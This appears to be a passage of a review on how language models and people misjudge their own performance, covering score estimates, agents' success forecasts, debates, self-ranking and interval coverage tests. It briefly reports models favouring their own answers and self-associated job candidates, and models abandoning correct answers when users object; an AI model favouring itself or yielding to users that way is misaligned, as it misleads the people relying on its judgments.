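A person's confidence ratings for individual answers should add up to the total score they expect, but they usually add up to more. *The confidence-frequency effect*, a paper named after this discrepancy, cites an estimate that confidence in single answers exceeds confidence in the whole test by about 15 percent.

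Gigerenzer and colleagues think that people use a cue to judge a single answer but their past scores to estimate a total. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, quotes both sides of a later dispute about what the discrepancy means. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that confidence in individual items is generally too high while estimates of the total tend to be low. Gigerenzer argued that the difference need not be an error, and noted in his 1991 paper that many schools of probability distinguish the probability of a single event from a long-run frequency. The distinction matters less here, because if the ratings add up to 16 and the direct estimate is 13, at least one of them is a bad prediction of the score.

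Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried both formats on three models from 2024, using nine sets of science questions that ranged from high-school to expert level. In one version, the model answered a question and rated its answer. In another, it answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In a third, it read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, and it answered them in response to a separate prompt.

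| Average ECE, in points | Rating each answer | Total, after answering | Total, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The paper's own averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o seem to have changed places, so these come from its results for the nine separate sets.)

All three models estimated their total scores most accurately when they didn't answer the questions first. The difference was largest on hard questions. On expert-level physics, Claude 3 Sonnet answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 65 points when it estimated its total after answering and 17 points when it estimated without answering.

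But leaving out the answers mainly made the models less confident, which doesn't help on easy questions. In college biology, Llama 3 70B got 90% of the questions right, and its ECE was 1.4 points with item ratings and 17.1 with the answer-free estimate. A model that is right 90% of the time can't be more than ten points overconfident on average, so much of that error must have been underestimation.

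Xu and colleagues suggest that the work of producing an answer interferes with judging it. Models may also be more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of the four options on multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be correct, so the ratings should total 100%. They totalled between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when the user appeared to have given it.

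### Forecasts and later estimates

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) directly asked people and chatbots to estimate their total scores. They ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, using the best free versions of the chatbots available at the time.

In the first two studies, participants predicted the results of American football games and the winners of nine Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%. Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, while people slightly underestimated their scores. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate for the Oscars matched its average score of 6.13 out of nine, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because all 15 of its attempts were about the same ceremony.

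The other three studies also asked for a forecast. Participants first did a few practice questions and learned the correct answers. They then forecast their score on the main test, took it without feedback while rating each answer, and estimated how many they had got right. One test had 20 hand-drawn sketches to identify. Another had 22 trivia questions about obscure numbers, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades, based on data that nobody could look up. Between 110 and 164 people took each test. Each model took the sketch test 30 times and the other two 100 times.

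| Average number correct | Forecast | Later estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (of 20)** | | | |
| People | 13.10 | 12.87 | 12.38 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 12.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.93 |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.15 | 9.69 | 11.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 17.21 | 13.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 16.47 | 9.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 16.16 |
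| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 13.16 |
| **University (of 30)** | | | |
| People | 17.96 | 16.72 | 15.45 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 22.92 | 16.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 20.24 | 16.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 19.28 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 14.10 |

Most of the forecasts were too high. The exceptions among the models were the two versions of Claude Sonnet, which also had the highest scores on their tests.

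People lowered their estimates after all three tests. The models raised theirs in eight of ten cases, though one of those increases was tiny. The extreme case was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which recognised about one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimate both times and came closer to its real score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also improved, by raising an estimate that had been too low. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a news article from the researchers' university, therefore goes slightly too far in reporting that only the humans seemed able to adjust.

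Adjusting their estimates did not always make people more accurate. Their average error, counting misses in either direction, clearly fell on the sketches, from 2.95 to 2.36. On the university questions the improvement was borderline significant. On the trivia test they had forecast their average score almost perfectly, then lowered their estimate below the score expected from guessing. The safest conclusion is that taking a test made people less confident but usually did not have that effect on these models.

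In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer suggests that people notice which questions felt easy or hard, and that the models lack this feeling. Another possible explanation is that the conversation contained the model's rating of every answer by the end of the test, and if those ratings were too high, a total based on them would be too high as well. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Sonnet greatly overestimated its totals on hard questions in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where it answered ten questions without rating each one.

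The studies also show why the sign of an error matters. On the trivia test, people's forecasts missed their scores by 3.51 questions on average and ChatGPT-4o's missed by 3.39, so Cash and colleagues count the two as equally accurate. But people's errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so their forecasts averaged only 0.37 questions too low. ChatGPT-4o consistently overestimated its score, by an average of 3.33 questions.

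A hundred runs of one model also differ from a hundred people because the model gives similar answers each time. ChatGPT-4o's trivia forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 3.78 for people. The runs measure its typical forecast precisely, but they are weak evidence of how other models would behave. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), discusses these results alongside a study in which models tended to be underconfident on a coaching task.

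### Predicting success before a task

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Users would like to know whether an agent will succeed before they give it a task. Researchers usually ask the agent for its probability of success on each task, then compare the average with the share of tasks it completes. The difference is still a confidence gap, but the agent gives its rating before the attempt.

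A reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it states a probability, which makes it hard to get a genuine forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore turned reasoning off for the short tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python problems, and every model overestimated its success rate. Stronger Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

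The researchers then tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine problems in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for solving a problem it accepted and lost a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Every model still predicted success more than half the time after seeing its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, which is evidence that those probabilities reflect the expectations the models act on. It also shows how overestimation can cost money.

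Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested leading models from late 2025 on longer tasks. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which requires agents to change several files of real software. Before any work began, a model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It could read the code but not run or edit it.

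Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three more recent models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2 is a large model with publicly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model saw only the task description before it estimated its probability of success. It then attempted every task 32 times, so the researchers could compare each forecast with a measured success rate instead of a single success or failure.

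| Model and test | Average forecast | Actual success | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaddour and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro** | | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| **Suvarna and colleagues, easier test** | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| **Suvarna and colleagues, harder test** | | | |
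| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 |

(Most of the forecasts are sums of the reported gaps and success rates.)

We can expect some overestimation on tests that a model mostly fails, but GLM-5.2 overestimated itself even on a test where it succeeded nearly three times in four. The models in the second study lowered their forecasts a good deal on the harder test, but not quite enough, so their gaps grew by only two or three points. The ChatGPT model that forecast its success on open mathematical conjectures, described earlier, had a gap of about 51 points, so newer and stronger models can make the same error when the problems are hard enough.

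A model's forecast can also reflect the difficulty of the task but not the model's own ability. On one task about a web server, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, their forecasts were 96% and 18%, and both were close to the actual success rates.

### Confidence during and after the work

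An agent could correct its forecast as it works. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a rating given partway through a task should refer to the task's final outcome, because more than one next step may be reasonable.

The evidence on how such ratings change during a task is mixed. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a rating after every step on 499 software tasks. Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% after a quarter of the work, 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27%. Between the last two of these points, the estimate went from ten points too high to ten points too low, but its ECE hardly changed, from 19 points to 21.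 The prompt may have partly caused the fall, since it told the models to look for signs of confusion. The lower confidence wasn't very useful, because it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 46 percentage points halfway through and 34 at the end. Both figures match the gap between average confidence and success rate, so practically all of the error was overconfidence.

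The models still overestimated their success when Kaddour and colleagues showed them a completed solution. Their average estimates were 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a smaller comparison with 25 solutions, Gemini gave GPT's work an average of 91%, compared with 72% for its own. Some apparent self-overestimation may therefore be a tendency to accept plausible code, whoever wrote it.

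Telling the models to search for bugs first reduced the gaps to between 20 and 40 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered its confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally. A standard statistical adjustment of its original estimates worked much better, cutting the ECE to one point. But the adjustment doesn't change how the estimates rank the solutions, and that ranking was little better than chance. A randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time. An evaluator can therefore correct a model's average overestimation this way and still not know which solutions will fail.

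## Overplacement: how a model ranks itself against other systems and people

A model that overestimates its own score does not necessarily rank itself too high, because it may overestimate everyone else's score by just as much. To test whether it does rank itself too high, an evaluator has to choose a test and the systems or people the model will compare itself with, and she needs everyone's actual scores.

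Whether a model overplaces itself can depend on the comparison group. On the trivia test that Cash and colleagues gave to people and chatbots, ChatGPT-4o predicted that it would get 17.1 of the 22 questions right, and it got 13.8. People averaged 11.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 16.2. Nobody asked ChatGPT-4o to predict the others' scores, but suppose it had predicted 15 for both. Its predicted lead over each would have been 2.1 questions, close to its actual lead of 2.3 over people. But it scored about 2.4 lower than Claude, so it would have overplaced itself by 4.5 questions in that comparison.

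If an evaluator asks only whether a model is better than "other AI models", she leaves the choice of comparison group to the model. The phrase could mean the best systems on the market or every model ever released, most of which are weaker. The group also changes with each new release, so a model whose training data ended a year ago might describe last year's models correctly and still be wrong about today's.

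### Direct and indirect questions

A direct question asks respondents to rank themselves, for example by saying whether they are better than most people or which tenth of the population they belong to. An indirect question asks them to estimate their own score and then someone else's, and the researcher compares the two. Moore and Healy used the indirect method.

Direct questions can be ambiguous even when the comparison group is clear. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives the example of a man who has never taken an IQ test. He thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. The median IQ is 100. He could reasonably call himself above average, because he thinks there is a 55% chance that his IQ is above 100, or below average, because his expected IQ is 97.

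Rating scales can also make people look overconfident when they agree about how skilled each of them is. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) describes two drummers who agree that one of them keeps time with 80% accuracy and the other with 30%. Each rates their own skill against the other's on a scale from −5 to 5. If the better drummer answers 4 and the worse one −2, their ratings average 1 instead of zero, which the usual method would count as overconfidence.

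The indirect method avoids both problems because it produces two numbers that the evaluator can check, but it doesn't show how sure the respondent is of winning. A model that expects to beat a rival by one point might think it is almost certain to win, or about as likely to lose as to win. To find out, the evaluator can ask for the probability that the model will outscore a particular opponent. This probability has a clear meaning, and she can compare it with the results.

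### Why most people can rationally rate themselves above the median

Psychologists have often treated it as a sign of bias when most people rate themselves above the median. In a 1981 survey by Svenson, for example, 77% of Swedish participants considered themselves safer drivers than the median. As noted in the first section, such a survey cannot show which respondents are wrong. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that all the respondents may be judging their evidence correctly.

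Their example is a population of drivers, a third of them bad, a third average and a third good. In a given period, a bad driver has an 80% chance of causing an accident, an average driver has a 40% chance and a good driver has none. At first, no driver knows which kind they are. After one period, 60% of the drivers have not caused an accident. By Bayes's law, each of these drivers has a five in nine chance of being good, three in nine of being average and one in nine of being bad. They should all rate themselves above the median, so 60% of the population does.

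The other 40% caused an accident, and they should assign a probability of two thirds to being bad drivers and one third to being average drivers. Averaged over the whole population, the probability of being each kind of driver is one third, which matches the actual proportions. The apparent contradiction arises only because the survey reduces each person's beliefs to a single ranking.

The majority can be much larger than 60%. Suppose only the few worst performers fail a test. Everyone who passes then has slightly better than even odds of being above the median, and has good reason to say so.

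### What would show a real bias

Benoît, Dubra and Moore give three tests that a rational population should pass. The first needs only people's stated beliefs. If 80% of a group each claim at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30%, then together they expect at least 40% of the group to be there, which is impossible. In general, if a share *x* of the group claim at least a probability *q* of being in the top share *y*, then

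*q* × *x* ≤ *y*.

At most 60% of people can correctly claim at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30%. In Svenson's survey, 82.5% of American participants placed themselves in the top 30%, which is too many if they meant that they had at least a 50% chance of being there.

In the second test, which also uses people's actual ranks, at least 80% of those who claim at least an 80% chance of being in the top half should be there. In the third, everyone's stated probabilities of being in the top half should average 50%. All three tests assume that people know roughly how hard the task is and how much abilities vary. An unexpectedly easy quiz could lead everyone to rank themselves higher at once.

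Benoît and colleagues applied these tests in two experiments with easy quizzes. In the first, 129 people saw sample questions and then chose between betting on their own rank and drawing a poker chip from a bag with known odds. 74% preferred a bet on being in the top half to a 50% chance of winning $10, which is compatible with rational beliefs even though it looks like overconfidence. About 52% preferred a bet on being in the top 30%, which is also compatible with rational beliefs because the limit for this bet is 60%. But only 33% of the people who made this bet won it, when at least half should have. If their beliefs had been rational, a result this bad would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

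In the second experiment, 74 students gave their probability of being in the top half, which averaged 67.2%. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who had answered three or four correctly were nearly as confident, but only about 40% of them succeeded. But the rewards for accuracy were small. A student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, and some people may have been willing to pay that to bet on themselves. Among other experiments that meet the same standard, two found overplacement, while two, including Moore and Healy's, did not find a general tendency to overplace.

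These tests need some adjustment for language models, because a hundred runs of one model can all correctly rank it above the median if that model really is the best. An evaluator can instead ask each model in a pool for its chance of being in the pool's top half. If the average is well above 50%, the models are overplacing themselves as a group, and she can establish this before any of them takes the test. She needs their scores to find out which models are responsible.

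### Imagined opponents

Xu and colleagues also applied a version of Moore and Healy's overplacement measure to their three models. After each model had estimated its own score on ten science questions, the researchers described a person, A, as an expert in the subject, a layman or somebody chosen at random, and asked how many questions A could answer. To get A's "actual" score, they told the same model that it was an expert, a layman or a random person and had it answer the questions. Their formula was

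(estimate for A − A's score) − (own estimate − own score).

This has the opposite sign to Moore and Healy's formula, so a positive result means the model overestimated A by more than it overestimated itself. Xu and colleagues report "overplacement" towards experts and "underplacement" towards laymen in all three models. In the terms used here, the models underplaced themselves against experts and overplaced themselves against laymen. Llama and GPT-4o also overplaced themselves against the random person, while Claude's estimates were about right.

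The problem is that the score for the person being played is really the model's own. A model playing a layman still has its knowledge of physics, and accuracy stayed much the same whichever role the models played. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right both as itself and as a layman, and it estimated seven for itself and three for the layman. The study would count this as a four-point error in the comparison. But each question has four options, so guessing alone would average 2.5, and a real layman might well score three. Compared with that person, the model would have overplaced itself by one point. The results do show that the models' estimates follow the description of the person, as they should if the person is real, but we can't tell whether they follow it too closely without testing real experts and laymen.

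In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they have worked this out too, the best guess is about 22, and perfectly rational players who all know that the others are rational choose zero. Kim told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models or AI models "like you", and ran each version 50 times per model.

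Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and zero against both "other AI models" and models "like you". Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank other AIs above humans is much stronger than the evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs, since 13 of the 21 had the same median guess against both kinds of AI.

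A low guess also reflects a belief about the opponents, which may be correct. A guess of 20 makes sense for a player who expects the others to average 30, and Kim notes that people in real experiments most often guess between about 22 and 33. Guessing zero against similar models implies that they are equally rational. Nobody played against the models, so there are no scores to show whether they overplaced themselves.

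### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) gave each model a real opponent, pairing ten models in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speech, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech.

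Exactly one side wins each debate, so half of all debaters win and the ratings should average 50%. Whoever won, the opening ratings were therefore too high by about 23 points on average, and the closing ratings by about 33. This applies the reasoning of the third test above to a group of two.

A single pair of ratings that sums to more than 100% is weaker evidence. At least one of the ratings must be too high for that debate, but both debaters may have reasoned well from what they knew. Benoît and Dubra illustrate this with two firms, one better managed than the other, that each take a test. The better firm always passes, and the weaker firm passes half the time. A firm that passes should therefore give itself a two-thirds chance of being the better one. If both pass, their probabilities sum to 133%. If the weaker firm fails, it knows that it is the weaker one, and the sum is 67%. Over many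 pairs of firms, the sum averages 100%.

Prasad and Nguyen report that both sides ended with ratings of at least 75% in 61.7% of the debates. They call this logically impossible, which is too strong for a single debate but correct for such a large share of them. For 75% ratings to be correct 75% of the time, every debate in which both sides are that confident has to be balanced by two in which only the eventual winner is, so well-calibrated debaters could both reach 75% in at most a third of their debates. The models also had little private information left by the closing speeches, since each had read everything except the other's last speech.

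These ratings concern a contest with two outcomes, so any one debater's ratings mix overplacement with overprecision, just as item confidence mixes overestimation with overprecision. Averaging the ratings across debaters helps to separate the two. If debaters were only overprecise, they would be too sure of losing about as often as they were too sure of winning, and their ratings would still average about 50%.

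In debates between different models, the average doesn't show which models overplaced themselves, because a model that gave itself a 79% chance might have been the best debater. Prasad and Nguyen tried to find out by using a jury of AI models to judge the debates. But the jurors disagreed with one another, gave different verdicts on identical debates, and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time.

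They avoided this problem by having each model debate a copy of itself. The two sides then have equal ability, so a model's ratings should average 50% if it argues both sides equally often.

| Average rating of own chance of winning | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
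| Copies, also told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, with each side's ratings visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In the debates in the second row, opening ratings differed widely between models. A small model derived from DeepSeek R1 put its chance of winning at 77% on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 43%, though each average comes from only 12 ratings. When the researchers told the models that their chance was 50%, the opening ratings averaged exactly 50%, but the models may have just repeated the number.

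It is less clear whether the models were comparing themselves with their opponents at all. In another version, the researchers told each model that its opponent was a highly skilled debater, although it was again a copy of the model. Opening ratings averaged 63.9%, almost the same as when the models were told to expect an equal. A model that was judging its chances against the opponent should have lowered its rating. The models may instead have been rating how persuasive their own speeches were, without taking much account of the other side. This would also explain why it helped to tell them to consider how their opponent could win. With that instruction, average ratings rose by only three percentage points during the debate, from 67% to 70%.

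People make a similar error. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But the students' ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about eight for the opening ratings in debates between different models. Some of the students evidently expected to lose, which the models rarely did.

### Favouring one's own answers

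A model might also rank itself too high because it rates the same work more favorably when the work is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this by having six open-weight models rate the same multiple-choice answers both as their own and as the user's.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. It was 16 points when confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to the word "true". The difference varied a great deal between models. With stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. A smaller check on GPT-5.2 found differences of 8 to 22 points.

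This is a clean test of whether a model favours itself, because the answer is identical in both versions. A model that rates its own essay above a rival's may have written the better essay, but here a difference in quality can't explain the gap. Flattery of the user would push the ratings the other way. The design isn't perfect, since the wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". And because the models rated all four options, most of the answers presented as a model's own were wrong, and many were ones it would not have chosen. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had really chosen it.

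However, the experiment doesn't measure placement, because the user in it has no score. Nobody asked the models how many questions the user would get right, and a model could favour its own answers on individual questions while expecting the user to do better on the whole test. To measure placement this way, an evaluator would have to collect genuine answers from the model and a rival, have the model rate both sets, and compare the difference in average ratings with the difference in accuracy.

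The favouritism may not extend to other kinds of work either. In the previous section's comparison of coding agents, Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions as more likely to be correct than its own. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured job candidates and software associated with themselves in 20 of 24 tests. The preference depended partly on which model the researchers told them they were. These ratings had no correct values, so they cannot show whether a model rates its own abilities too highly.

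### Checked predictions about other systems

No published study appears to have asked a language model to predict its own score and the score of a named rival or a group of people, and then used the real scores to check whether the model ranked itself too high. A few studies come close.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models (counting three twice, with and without reasoning) predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Most of these tested conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared both sets of predictions with measured behaviour. Even when the models had read the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about AI agents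 in general did no worse, with a correlation of 0.28. On the one evaluation that measured capability, the correlations were 0.43 for predictions about themselves and 0.40 for predictions about agents in general.

A correlation shows whether a model knows which situations will give it trouble, but not whether it ranks itself too high, because adding ten points to every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar also compared the levels of the predictions. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If "capable AI agents" meant the models in the study, this gap would be overplacement, though in good behaviour instead of test scores, because the real differences between each model and the group must average out to zero. But the phrase doesn't refer to particular systems, and the models may have been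 comparing themselves with worse-behaved ones.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared how well Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B could each predict which questions it and the other model would answer correctly. When they saw only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and also at predicting Llama's. When they could also see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. Neither model had any advantage in predicting its own results. The study compared the accuracy of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether either model expected to beat the other.

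In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents scored their own and one another's work. On a test of common misconceptions, the agents' accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores their peers gave them and 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Poor self-judgment probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because combining scores from several peers removes much of the random error that remains in a single self-rating.

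People tend to overplace themselves on easy tests and underplace themselves on hard ones. Moore and Healy's theory is that people have better information about their own performance than about anyone else's, so they revise their own expected score further. Models may not share this pattern if they have no better information about themselves than about one another. A model should then revise its estimates for itself and a rival by the same amount, and the difficulty of the test should not affect how it ranks itself. An evaluator could check this by having a model predict its own score and a rival's on an easy test and a hard one.

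## How to test and score a model's intervals

An evaluator can measure overestimation and overplacement by comparing a model's best guesses with the real scores. Measuring overprecision also requires a range around each guess, and the standard test is to count how often these ranges contain the true value.

### The coverage test

The evaluator first chooses questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a river or next month's rainfall in Lisbon. She needs to know the answers by the time she scores the test, but the model shouldn't be able to recall them exactly. If it can, it can give a very narrow range and still be right, which raises its coverage without testing how well it judges its uncertainty.

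*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions that news reports settled between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested only models whose training data ended earlier. But one of its sample questions asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure governments had agreed on in November 2024. A model could have seen that answer in training, which would make it look less overconfident than it is. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that questions picked for their surprising answers cause the opposite problem, because they can exaggerate overconfidence.

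Next, the tester fixes a nominal level, usually 90%, and asks for the model's 5% and 95% quantiles. If she asks only for "a 90% range", the model could leave the remaining 10% entirely on one side of it. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, a guide to scoring COVID-19 forecasts, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) consider only central intervals, which leave equal probability on each side, because each bound is then a definite quantile.

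The evaluator should decide in advance how to score awkward cases. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) counts a true value exactly on a boundary as a hit, a choice that matters when the answers are small whole numbers. About 4% of the ranges in that study were unusable, mostly because people gave a quantity when the question asked for a percentage, or the reverse. A model might swap its bounds, or answer in thousands when the question asks for millions. The evaluator should report how many such replies there were, because dropping them may remove some of the worst misses.

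Finally, the tester divides the number of hits by the number of ranges and compares the result with the nominal level. A model with 75 hits in 100 ranges has 75% coverage, 15 points below a nominal level of 90%.

### How many misses are too many

Even a perfectly calibrated model will not get exactly 90 hits in every 100. If the questions are unrelated, the share of hits varies from test to test with a standard error of

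√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.

If a model gives 90% intervals for 100 questions and only 75 contain the true answer, its coverage is five standard errors too low. A calibrated model would do this badly about once in 75,000 tests. The same percentage is much weaker evidence of overprecision on a short test. With 20 questions, a calibrated model has about a 4% chance of 15 hits or fewer.

This calculation shows that the model's coverage is below 90%, but it doesn't give the exact figure. For 75 hits in 100, a 95% range for the true coverage is about 66% to 82%.

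Related questions make the result less conclusive. Suppose ten of the questions are about house prices in ten cities, and the model's training data predates a doubling in prices. The model may miss all ten for the same reason, so the evaluator learns little more from them than from one question. If the 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, and hits within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, to almost 0.06. The shortfall is then only 2.6 standard errors, and that figure is approximate because there are so few groups.

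An evaluator needs different questions to measure coverage. Repeating one question doesn't help much, because the true value is the same each time. If a model always gives the same range for the length of the Nile, that range will contain the true length every time or never. Repeated runs do show how much a model's ranges vary.

### How people do on the same test

People usually do much worse than 75%. McKenzie and colleagues put the typical coverage of people's 90% intervals at 30% to 60%, and their own participants averaged about 40%. Asking for a higher confidence level doesn't solve the problem. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 quantities, and only 43% of the intervals contained the truth. The same paper cites an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which students' 98% intervals missed 42% of the time instead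 of 2%.

Some of this shortfall may come from how people understand the request. Yaniv and Foster told another group to give whatever range they "felt comfortable with", and these ranges were about as wide as the 95% intervals. Yaniv and Foster think people want their estimates to be informative as well as accurate, so they use the width of a range to suggest how large their error might be, rather than to set limits they are almost certain of. In an earlier study, the two researchers told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked them to compare two estimates of the number. Nine in ten preferred "140–150", which is wrong, to "50–300", which is correct but much less informative.

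A language model could have picked up the same habit from human writing. Asking for 50% and 90% intervals on the same questions is one way to check. If the model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as the 50% one. If the two are about equally wide, the nominal level has little effect on the model's intervals, and its stated "90%" is weak evidence of how sure it is.

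### Why coverage can mislead

Coverage doesn't measure how useful a model's ranges are. A model could hit a 90% target exactly by giving an infinite range for nine questions out of ten and a range that is certain to miss for the tenth. Real models don't do this, but the example shows why evaluators should also report the ranges' sharpness, for example as an average width.

Coverage also doesn't show whether a range missed because it was too narrow or in the wrong place. If a model gives a range of 100 to 200 and the true value is 230, the range could have been too narrow or too low, because a best guess is nearly always off by some amount and the range is meant to allow for that.

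With many questions, the evaluator can check whether a model's misses tend to fall in one direction. The true answer should be above a central 90% interval 5% of the time and below it 5% of the time. If a model has 25 misses, with the true answer above its range in 13 and below it in 12, its ranges are probably too narrow. If the true answer is above the range in all 25, the model is consistently guessing too low. This check only detects errors that the questions share. If a model guesses far too high in geography and far too low in economics, its ranges may look merely too narrow until the evaluator separates the subjects.

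Experts and novices can have similar coverage for different reasons. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals about both the university and the industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. On questions about percentages, experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have raised their coverage, but the intervals were also narrower, which almost cancelled the gain. On questions about quantities, where experts did not narrow their intervals in the same way, their coverage was somewhat higher than novices', at 43% against 36%.

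A newer language model might know much more than an older one and still have the same coverage. To see the improvement, an evaluator would have to compare the widths of the models' ranges and the distances from their midpoints to the true values.

### Comparing the implied error with the actual error

The width of a 90% interval implies an average error. If the belief is normally distributed, the average distance between the best guess and the truth should be about a quarter of that width. An interval from 100 to 200 therefore implies an average error of about 24. If the model's errors average 60 on questions where it gives intervals this wide, the intervals are only 40% as wide as they should be.

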